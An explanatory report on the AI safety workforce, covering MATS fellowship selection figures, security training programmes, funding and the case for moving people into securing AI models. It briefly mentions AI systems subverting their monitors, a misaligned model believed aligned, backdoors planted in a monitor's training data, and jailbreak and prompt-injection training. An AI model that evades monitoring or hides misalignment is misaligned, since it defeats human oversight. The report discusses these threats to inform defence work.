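The narrow count is more useful for judging how many people are working on defences that do not exist yet, such as SL5 data centres or ways to verify a treaty, because the wide count can rise without any progress on these. If a developer grew from 3,000 employees to 4,000 and kept 5 to 10% of them in security, it would add 50 to 100 people to the wide count, about as many as Chaver's whole shortlist or more, even if none of them worked on a shortlisted problem.

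## How people are trained, hired and moved between streams

People usually enter AI safety research by taking an introductory course, winning a place on a fellowship, working with a mentor for a few months and then applying for jobs. Experienced security professionals have some shorter routes, and frontier developers can reassign existing staff. A person's stream depends partly on interest and partly on practical matters, such as which mentors have places, which skills help applicants pass the selection tests and who provides the funding.

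### Introductory courses

University groups and BlueDot Impact, a course provider, teach the basics of AI safety. Some courses already ask people to pick a direction. The Oxford group, for example, offered a choice between technical work and governance, with no obvious option for people who wanted to defend data centres.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 people who run AI safety organisations. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach enough about AI to get somebody hired if they are talented or have spent one to three years building a relevant skill. They made an exception for technical AI research. An engineer who wants to guard a developer's network could therefore apply after a course, while somebody who wants to invent new defences will probably need a fellowship or a research record first.

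### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

MATS offers the best view of the next step, because detailed figures exist for one of its intakes. The summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. People apply first to tracks and later to mentor groups within them. (MATS calls the mentor groups "streams", as MATS's *Winter 2026* explains.)

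Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screen, in which a language model removed people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and 804 people went on to choose mentor groups. The groups reviewed their applicants and ranked the 189 they wanted, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

The table breaks this down by the tracks that people ticked at the start. Compute infrastructure was the track nearest to security.

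| Track | Applicants | Reached the mentor groups | Ranked by a group | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical (machine-learning experiments) | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

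Six of the 277 applicants who ticked compute infrastructure got an offer, or about one in 46, compared with one in 16 for the empirical track. At the overall rate, about 16 of them would have received offers. Six or fewer would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The rows overlap because applicants could tick several tracks. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 choices, and the 126 offers appear 186 times in the table. The table also doesn't show which group accepted each person. Someone who ticked both empirical and compute infrastructure and then joined an interpretability group counts in both rows, so fewer than six people may have gone on to do security work under the compute infrastructure track.

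The figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which has no named author and sits outside MATS's main website. It is one of 31 linked analyses, whose overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and draws on application records, mentors' ratings of fellows and an alumni survey. Hardly anyone outside MATS could have had those records, and the size of the intake matches MATS's official description, so the analysis is very probably internal. One note mentions saving a data error to "project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work.

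The counts look sound and are safer to use than the comments on them, some of which look wrong. According to one comment, the theory and compute infrastructure tracks had higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages, but the table shows the reverse for compute infrastructure. Only 77% of its applicants passed the first screen, against 87 to 95% in the other tracks. It also had the lowest pass rate in the scoring that followed and the lowest share of ranked people who received offers. Its rate was higher than those of the two governance tracks when mentor groups decided whom to rank, but still lower than the empirical track's. According to another comment, mentor groups ranked about 30% of the people who reached them, but the correct figure is 24% (189 out of 804).

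Weak applications may explain part of the low rate for compute infrastructure. The first screen was meant to remove only clearly unsuitable applicants, and it removed 23% of those who selected the track. Some of them may have been general IT staff attracted by the word "infrastructure". A shortage of mentors probably also contributed to the low rate.

### What the scoring rewarded

For the empirical track, MATS combined the scores into one number:

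- Research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%.
- Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%.
- MATS then multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was direct, adjacent or distant from the work of the groups they had chosen.

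The selection formula for MATS's empirical track gave machine-learning engineering 17.5% of the total weight and software engineering 10.5%, with no separate weight for security skills. MATS puts red-teaming and adversarial robustness in that track, so a professional hacker who wanted to study jailbreaks had to compete under this formula.

Suppose a machine-learning student and a penetration tester each score 80 for research and 80 for soft skills. The student scores 80 for machine-learning engineering, 60 for software and 70 for mathematics, and the graders consider the student's research directly relevant. The tester scores 20, 80 and 50 on the same three skills, and the graders consider the tester's research distant. With these invented scores and MATS's actual proportions, the student ends up with 77 and the tester with 51. The relevance multiplier accounts for 16 of the 26 points between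 them, so a grader who recognised penetration testing as good preparation for attacking chatbots would remove most of the gap.

Other parts of the selection probably favoured insiders too. According to MATS, the strongest references came from AI safety organisations, and a publication record was among the most consistent predictors of a fellow later being rated highly by mentors. Someone from a bank's security team or an intelligence agency is unlikely to have such a reference and may not be allowed to publish.

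There is little evidence that the tests find the right people. In three intakes, a standard coding test predicted fairly well who got in but had almost no connection with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Everything in the applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive intakes. The overview's summary gives this as "at most ~25%", but two of its own figures are higher. Part of the problem is that nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done. But with results this noisy, MATS must be turning away some people who would have done as well as those it took, and in a track with 14 ranked candidates a few such mistakes make a large difference.

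### Which mentors are available

A fellow can only work on what some mentor wants to supervise. For winter 2027, MATS replaced the five tracks of the summer with seven, and compute infrastructure appears to have become systems security. The mentor groups listed on MATS's website are spread as follows:

| Track | Mentor groups |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 |
| Policy and governance | 11 |
| Biosecurity | 9 |
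| Theory | 6 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 |
| Systems security | 4 |

The tracks have 74 entries in total but only 56 different groups, because some groups appear in more than one track. Of the four security groups, Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman's is also in policy and governance, and Daniel Kang's is also in the empirical track. Only Gabriel Kulp's laboratory and the SL5 Task Force are in the security track alone. The four groups have about seven named mentors, who would train eight or nine fellows at the summer's ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor.

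The four groups would train a newcomer very differently. Kang's fellows build demonstrations that hack real AI products, to force companies to fix the underlying weaknesses. Kulp's fellows extend the search for side channels from chips to power supplies and chillers, while Baker and Friedman's fellows work on verification. Fellows with the SL5 Task Force work with frontier developers to help build a prototype of its high-security data centre. The task force expects the world to need such a data centre within one or two years, and says its group best suits strong engineers who want to lead a project or an organisation.

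For its security track, MATS asks for depth in at least one field, such as cryptography, chip design or finding flaws in software. It prefers machine-learning skills but does not require them. Earlier fellows' backgrounds include security teams at technology companies, government security work and hacking competitions. An undergraduate who has taken an introductory course could make a reasonable application to an interpretability group after a few months of practice, but would need years to acquire the depth the security track asks for.

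Calls for applications can also steer people toward particular streams. MATS's call for winter 2027 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, presented three of the program's seven tracks: founding, biosecurity, and policy and governance. It mentioned cybersecurity as a useful background for policy applicants. A security engineer who read only that post could have concluded that MATS wanted security people to work on policy.

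Some security work is done in other tracks. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* describes a mentor group that builds realistic tests of how well models defend networks. MATS labels the work both as evaluation of models' abilities and as AI systems security. The mentor, Zainab Ali Majid, used to investigate data breaches. Counting security fellows by track will miss those in groups like hers.

Once fellows have a mentor, they tend to stay. More than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, which lasts six to twelve months and pays $7,680 a month, a fifth more than the original stipend. A fellow can therefore spend well over a year on whatever problem the original twelve-week placement offered. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, twice the limit for non-technical fellows. This helps fellows who train models much more than those who need lab equipment such as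 an oscilloscope.

### From a fellowship to a job

According to MATS, 75% of its fellows who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. MATS doesn't publish the figure by track, so outsiders can't tell whether it is higher or lower for security fellows.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, April 2026) reviews about three years of public documents on hiring in the field. Zurek found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Even if the field is several times larger than that count, it can't give all of the fellows research jobs.

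Employers complain of a shortage, which Zurek attributes to a lack of senior people. New researchers need supervision, but few organisations have anyone to supervise them, so organisations hire only people who can work alone. Interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS support this explanation. According to Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time, several programmes also leave places unfilled.

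A shortage of senior people should favour security professionals, many of whom have spent a decade working without close supervision. They rarely know the AI safety field, but Barnes's survey suggests that a short course can fix that for most jobs outside research. The survey is also some evidence against the view that security is the main gap. The 38 leaders said the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who understand AI. Security specialists were not on the published list, although nearly half of the AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board list security skills. The survey may have mostly reached research and policy organisations, which need fewer security staff than the companies do. The companies may also advertise many security jobs but fill them from the ordinary labour market without much trouble.

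### Routes for experienced security professionals

Zurek found very few programmes that train people for AI security, but counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance and guessed that a few hundred people finish them each year.

*Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a notice on the Effective Altruism opportunities board, describes a four-month remote research programme for working professionals, in which small teams work with expert advisers on securing advanced AI systems. (The notice carries a warning that an AI system wrote its text.) Applicants need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience of AI. They can work 8 to 30 hours a week, or about 140 to 520 hours in total. The programme pays only $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of the project, but someone working the minimum hours could keep a full-time job. MATS, by contrast, pays a monthly stipend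 and prefers people to move to one of its offices.

The AI Security Bootcamp is much shorter and is aimed at people with at least five years of hands-on security work. It ran in London in August 2025 and then for seven days in Singapore in April 2026, with 10 to 12 places. The organisers paid for the teaching and accommodation, and sent preparatory material on machine learning. They scheduled the week to overlap with one large hacker conference and end just before another, so that people already flying in for them could attend.

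Its curriculum is broader than MATS's security track. Participants practise jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors, and study how a program can break out of the software that isolates it on a shared chip. One day covers RAND's report on model weights. The last day covers the control of untrusted AI systems and the use of hardware to enforce agreements, which overlap with alignment and governance. For a professional who already knows how to attack a network, the week is probably a good way to find out which part of the field to join, though too short to produce any research.

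Each bootcamp has a dozen places, so it trains about one person for every 200 who finish a technical fellowship in a year. Including Heron would raise the total somewhat, and including MATS's security groups would add eight or nine people per intake. Even so, the programmes that specialise in security probably train well under 5% of the people who enter the field through fellowships. Including fellows on other tracks who study jailbreaks or measure hacking ability would raise this share.

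Zurek thinks starting more security programmes would be quite valuable, but that this depends on how models like Mythos change security work. If AI systems take over most of the search for software flaws, a programme that trains people to find flaws by hand would be out of date before its first fellows finished. Training in hardware, physical security or staff vetting looks safer. Zurek also warns that the review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS, and that its author had been in the field for only four months.

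### Who pays for security work

There seems to be no public breakdown of AI safety funding by stream. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which according to Zurek probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These grantmakers are short of time, so they leave some promising projects unfunded. Because there are so few of them, one grantmaker's interest in a subject can change the prospects of everyone who works on it. At least one person at Coefficient Giving, Chaver, has thought about what to fund in security.

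The developers also fund a small amount of outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. It has a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. More than 100 teams applied, and one of the calls for proposals was on cybersecurity. Judging by their titles, three of the projects measure what AI can do for hackers, including one about industrial control systems. None is about protecting model weights, chips or data centres.

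That pattern makes some commercial sense. A developer already pays its own staff to protect its weights and may not want to tell outsiders where the weak points are, whereas tests of hacking ability are useful to every developer and easy to share. But it means an academic who wants to study how to defend data centres has to look elsewhere, for example to government programmes or Coefficient Giving.

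Investors also fund AI security, since companies will buy a good security product whether or not they care about catastrophic risk. Halcyon, which invests in new organisations and makes grants, has offered a mentor group through MATS for people who want to found companies or nonprofits in AI safety, biosecurity or "critical cybersecurity". Fellows can start with a rough idea but have to build something. Interpretability researchers have fewer potential customers, and people who draft treaty proposals have almost none. Commercial money therefore draws people towards the parts of security that sell, such as monitoring AI agents, and gives them little reason to work on sealed enclosures for an inspection regime that doesn't exist yet.

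### Moving staff inside the companies

A developer can also put more people on safety or security without these programmes. Anthropic announced the largest such move so far known in detail on 30 November 2026, in its chief executive's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that the industry has to slow down enough to build AI safely, sets out principles for a law, and presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following those principles voluntarily.

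Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and longest stage of training a model) and inference (running finished models). Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*, so the two groups together are probably 2 to 4% of its staff. The share of its experienced model builders moved to this work must be considerably higher.

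Anthropic also put off the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News describes the six weeks as time to move the staff and make technical changes, such as new computing systems that make the weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

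How many of these people will work on security is unclear. Mathur lists security as one of four destinations, while Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, refers only to engineers joining Anthropic's safety team. Somebody who has spent years on reinforcement learning can start work on alignment almost at once, because the methods are much the same, but is no more likely than any other programmer to know how a spy gets into a network. The inference engineers are a better match for security, because they run the systems that hold the model weights and probably know better than a newly hired security expert how somebody could copy them. Judging by their previous jobs, most of the people seem likely to go into alignment and monitoring.

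## Whether more people should work on security

The fellowships train far more people for alignment than for security, and Anthropic's recent transfers probably favour alignment too. The main argument for moving more people into security is that alignment and governance can't succeed without it.

### Security as a precondition

Alignment researchers change how a model behaves, and policy staff decide who may use it and for what. Someone who steals the model's weights can get around both the changes and the restrictions. Lahav and Nevo argue in their talk that a hacker could therefore undo a developer's solution to alignment. As Lahav put it, "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Lin and colleagues also call security a prerequisite for safety, because attackers can target the safety mechanisms themselves.

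The case for security careers predates today's models. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, suggested the profession to people who want to reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR). In 2022 Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, asked their community to make security a priority.

80,000 Hours now goes further and says that most of the worst outcomes from AI follow from security failures. Its examples are a rogue state that steals weights, terrorists who jailbreak a model to design a virus, an AI system that subverts its monitors, and a secret training run that sets off an arms race. The claim depends partly on what counts as a security failure. An alignment researcher could call the subverted monitors an alignment failure, and a diplomat could call the secret training run a governance failure.

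*Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that sabotage would be enough for a catastrophe and easier than theft. A company at SL5 can tightly restrict what leaves its isolated network, but it still has to bring in large amounts of training data. An attacker could hide a backdoor in the data used to train the monitor, the trusted AI system that watches a more capable one. A well-aligned model may be easier to sabotage than a misaligned one, because its developer will put fewer controls around it and the attacker only has to undo its alignment.

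All this makes security necessary, but whether the next recruit should work on it depends on how much difference one more person would make in each stream.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a good outcome requires alignment, security and governance all to succeed, and that each succeeds or fails independently. The probability of a good outcome is then a × s × g, where a, s and g are the respective chances of success. Nobody has measured these chances, so the values used here are only illustrative, with 0.6 for alignment, 0.3 for security and 0.5 for governance.

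| Change | Calculation | Chance of a good outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.090 | |
| Add 0.1 to security | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Add 0.1 to governance | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| Add 0.1 to alignment | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.015 |

Improving one stream by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the product of the other two, so the gain is always largest for the weakest stream. Improving security helps most here only because it started lowest, at 0.3.

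Somebody more pessimistic about alignment, such as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would get a different ranking. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) thinks that if a company trains AGI in secret, the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. With alignment at 0.2 and the other two unchanged, adding 0.1 to alignment still gains 0.015, but adding 0.1 to security gains only 0.010.

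### Where the calculation fails

The three streams affect one another. The Apollo researcher expects strict security to slow research a great deal, and perhaps safety research most of all. The researcher thinks the most promising safety work for the next few years is probing the most capable model available to see how it responds, which requires wide access to it. In the illustration, raising security from 0.3 to 0.4 brings no overall gain if it also lowers alignment from 0.6 to 0.45.

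Security might also make governance harder by encouraging a race to build AGI. Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take* that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one first, but if theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes the same argument about rival states, for which better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse.

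Jordan admits he is puzzled that investors were putting $40 billion into OpenAI when several governments could probably have stolen the result. He also grants that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly fear misuse. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues the opposite about racing, that a developer can't put safety first without falling behind if rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, security has little effect on the race, and a secure lead at least gives the leader the option of slowing down.

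Other links between the streams make security more valuable than the formula suggests. Security staff may be able to contain a misaligned model, and if they succeeded in a fifth of such cases, the first factor would rise from 0.6 to 0.68. Partial security also helps, because a company that can't stop an intelligence service may still stop a terrorist group, and a state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists.

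The formula also leaves out diminishing returns. The next person probably adds more where few people work, which favours the security problems on Chaver's shortlist. But security may have a low chance of success because the strongest attackers are so capable, and ten more engineers would then barely raise that chance. In the illustration, a given improvement in security is worth twice the same improvement in alignment, so someone who would contribute more than twice as much to alignment as to security would do more good working on alignment.

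Perfect security would not be enough either. Setting security to 1 in the illustration raises the chance of a good outcome only to 0.3. A company can protect a misaligned model perfectly against theft and then give the model access to the company's own code, data and customers.

### Whether companies will pay for it themselves

If developers already have strong reasons to protect their models, donors and researchers could leave security to them. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), the companies, their lobbyists and policymakers who favour light regulation argue that companies need no onerous rules because they don't want to lose to China or cause a catastrophe. Lahav also accepts that companies have a strong commercial reason to protect such valuable property.

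Arnold rejects the conclusion because rival intelligence services already treat these companies as strategic targets, while the companies still operate like ordinary technology firms. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* explains more fully why self-interest isn't enough. A company may be hacked without the public finding out, in which case its users and national security suffer but the company doesn't. Brundage also thinks no leading developer is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers enough to send them to a rival. Companies therefore do as much as they think they can without losing ground to competitors, which won't keep out the most sophisticated states.

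*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three incidents at Anthropic in 2026 that fit this account. None required a foreign intelligence service. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.

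The objection still has some force, because companies will hire people to stop ordinary criminals whether or not anyone in AI safety encourages it, and job advertisements suggest that they are doing so. The shortfall is in protection against states and in tools that every developer could share. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund two such tools: confidential computing that works for models of commercial size, and open, well-documented software that lets employees run and adjust a model but not copy it. A company has little reason to build either for its competitors, so an additional researcher could probably accomplish more by working on them outside the companies than by joining a developer's security team.

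### How long protection against states takes to build

Some people worry that the effort is already late. Arnold says that secure data centres, protected supply chains and military-grade safeguards take years to build, while leading models improve within months. Jeffrey Ladish, who has worked on Anthropic's security team, argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that reaching SL5 could take five years of R&D. AI Lab Watch found that companies' published plans for powerful AI aimed only at SL3 or SL4. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly still not gone beyond SL3.

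If the SL5 Task Force meets its target, developers will have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If Ladish's figure of five years is closer and counts from now, they won't have it until 2031, which may be too late for the models that most need it. A long delay is a reason to recruit soon, since extra money later can't fully make up for lost years. It is also a reason to assign some recruits to cheaper measures that would stop criminals and weaker states in the meantime.

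Arnold proposes a tiered system that leaves low-risk models unregulated. For high-risk models, the government would audit data centres, rules would treat models and training methods as state secrets, and staff would have federal clearances. Brundage thinks requiring clearances for everyone at American frontier developers isn't viable, because so many essential employees are not citizens. The US government came close to testing this in June 2026, when it ordered that foreigners be cut off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

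Brundage instead proposes protecting mainly the weights of a few models, which most staff never need direct access to, and accepting that many research secrets will leak. This goal is more achievable than Arnold's, though the secrets alone might suffice for a state with enough chips.

### Whether AI will do the work

A person who retrains for security now might find in three years that AI systems do the job. Shlegeris (2024), in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, points out that by the time theft matters most, developers will have very capable AI to help prevent it. He runs Redwood Research, and his proposals concern disloyal insiders:

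- An AI system could read every command an employee types and block the most suspicious ones until a colleague has looked at them.
- Employees could describe a task in English and let an AI administrator carry it out, so that they no longer need the dangerous permissions themselves.
- AI could write the very detailed permission rules that security experts recommend and almost nobody outside the military has the patience to set up.
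- It could also investigate far more alarms than human staff have time for.

These measures could remove much of the inconvenience that makes companies reluctant to tighten security, but Shlegeris is "very unsure" that they would radically reduce the overall risk. The measures work only if the AI doing the monitoring is trustworthy and hard to jailbreak. He notes that defenders have one advantage, because a spy can't practise against the monitor. An employee who would have fooled it on the hundredth attempt may be fired after the first.

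Given his doubts, people will still be needed to test whether an employee can fool the monitors and whether the monitors are loyal. Better AI also helps attackers, who can use the same skills.

Automation is a poor reason to prefer another stream over security, because alignment researchers use the same models. It matters more when choosing work within security, where it favours designing checks on the AI systems that guard model weights.

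### Secrecy and concentrated power

Stronger security usually means that fewer people can see what a developer is doing. Kokotajlo fears a project in which a few dozen people must judge whether the latest system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides whether to believe them. Officials would hesitate to consult outsiders because any of them might leak information. Even if the system were aligned, that small group would hold unprecedented power. Kokotajlo expects spies to know more about AI projects than the public does, just as the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

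Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that engineers find their mistakes through openness. "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction," he writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). RUSI warns that once governments treat access to models as a matter of national security, a small group decides on access under terms that outsiders can't see. Companies that negotiate with a government individually also have little power to refuse it.

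Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, argued in July that keeping outside researchers on the same models as company staff might be worth more than a tenfold increase in their numbers. In the comments, a researcher working on AI control wrote that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue" for the work, and another commenter said that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its restrictions on AI research. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government lifted its own restrictions on the model on 30 June, but the company's filters stayed in place for most users.

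Guarding weights does not require keeping everything else secret, though. As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do, publishing the developer's argument that they are safe, and giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, while still keeping the weights from terrorists. He thinks this could bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to safety. A reader of Nardo's post added that companies will want interfaces secure enough for employees they don't fully trust, and that the same interfaces would make outside access cheaper. Security engineers would build these interfaces.

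This reply is convincing for protection through narrow interfaces but less so for isolated networks, because a researcher who needs to read the weights directly can't do it from outside an SL5 enclave. The danger also grows if a government merges the leading projects to protect them. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an analysis by the research group Forethought, tentatively concludes that such a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. People who work on security can reduce these dangers by choosing what they build, but executives and officials decide whether to keep a model secret.

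### Changing fields

Specialists lose much of their value when they change fields. Lin and colleagues say that safety and security rely on different tools and often on different expertise, so an interpretability researcher who moved into network defense would start almost from scratch, as would a network defender who moved into interpretability.

The objection holds for established researchers. Even if the same progress were worth twice as much in security, few would stay even half as productive after moving. But security people don't need to become alignment researchers to help. 80,000 Hours says most of the AI knowledge they need is conceptual and they can teach it to themselves, whereas the habit of looking for ways a system could fail takes time and practice. It also reports that many AI safety leaders have little hands-on security experience, and that some don't realise when their ideas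 repeat existing work in cybersecurity.

More people should therefore come into security mainly from two groups: newcomers who haven't yet specialised, and professionals who already do similar work elsewhere.

### Recruiting from the wider security profession

The world has about five million cybersecurity professionals, according to the founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company, in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*. If one in 10,000 moved into the field, that would be 500 people, about four times the number of contributors on Chaver's shortlist. (LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, but the founder has worked in Australia's signals intelligence agency and knows the profession well.)

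The founder gives several reasons why so few make the move. Salespeople have been offering security staff "revolutionary" AI products for more than a decade, and many staff no longer believe the claims. They follow different blogs and conferences from AI safety researchers. Their employers pay for training to prevent fines and ransomware, not the loss of control over a superintelligence. Those who become interested often can't find an obvious next job. Most people who finish the company's course on AI security say they are alarmed about the larger risks, but the founder acknowledges that they had already chosen to take the course.

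Demand from ordinary employers is also changing the pool of candidates. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports G7 figures from a consortium that Cisco founded. In the six months to March 2026, cybersecurity postings were 9.5% higher than a year earlier, and the share listing AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5%, which implies about 2.2 times as many postings for people with AI skills. Postings with senior titles grew by 65%, while junior postings grew by 5.9%.

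The growth in AI skills helps less than it seems to, because many of these employers want people who can supervise AI agents that sort through security alerts. That skill is useful for monitoring models but not for shielding data centres or inspecting chips. 80,000 Hours says the field's worst shortages are in infrastructure security, verification and hardware.

Experienced people will be hard to attract because other employers want them too. In the US, the median advertised salary for cybersecurity jobs that require AI skills is 14.9% above the median for the whole field. Nonprofits can sometimes match normal security salaries, according to 80,000 Hours, but may struggle to match that premium. They can offer unusual problems and a purpose, which will persuade some people. Funding for training may also help. Chaver lists courses that teach security engineers about AI risk among the projects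 that Coefficient Giving would like to support.

Junior people should be easier to find, since ordinary employers have created few new openings for them, but they are less useful at first. In AI safety organisations they may have no colleague with security experience to learn from, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in these jobs often have to set their own direction. Groups that already employ senior security staff, such as frontier developers, government institutes and the SL5 Task Force, are best able to take them. The number of juniors the field can train therefore depends largely on how many experienced people it recruits first.
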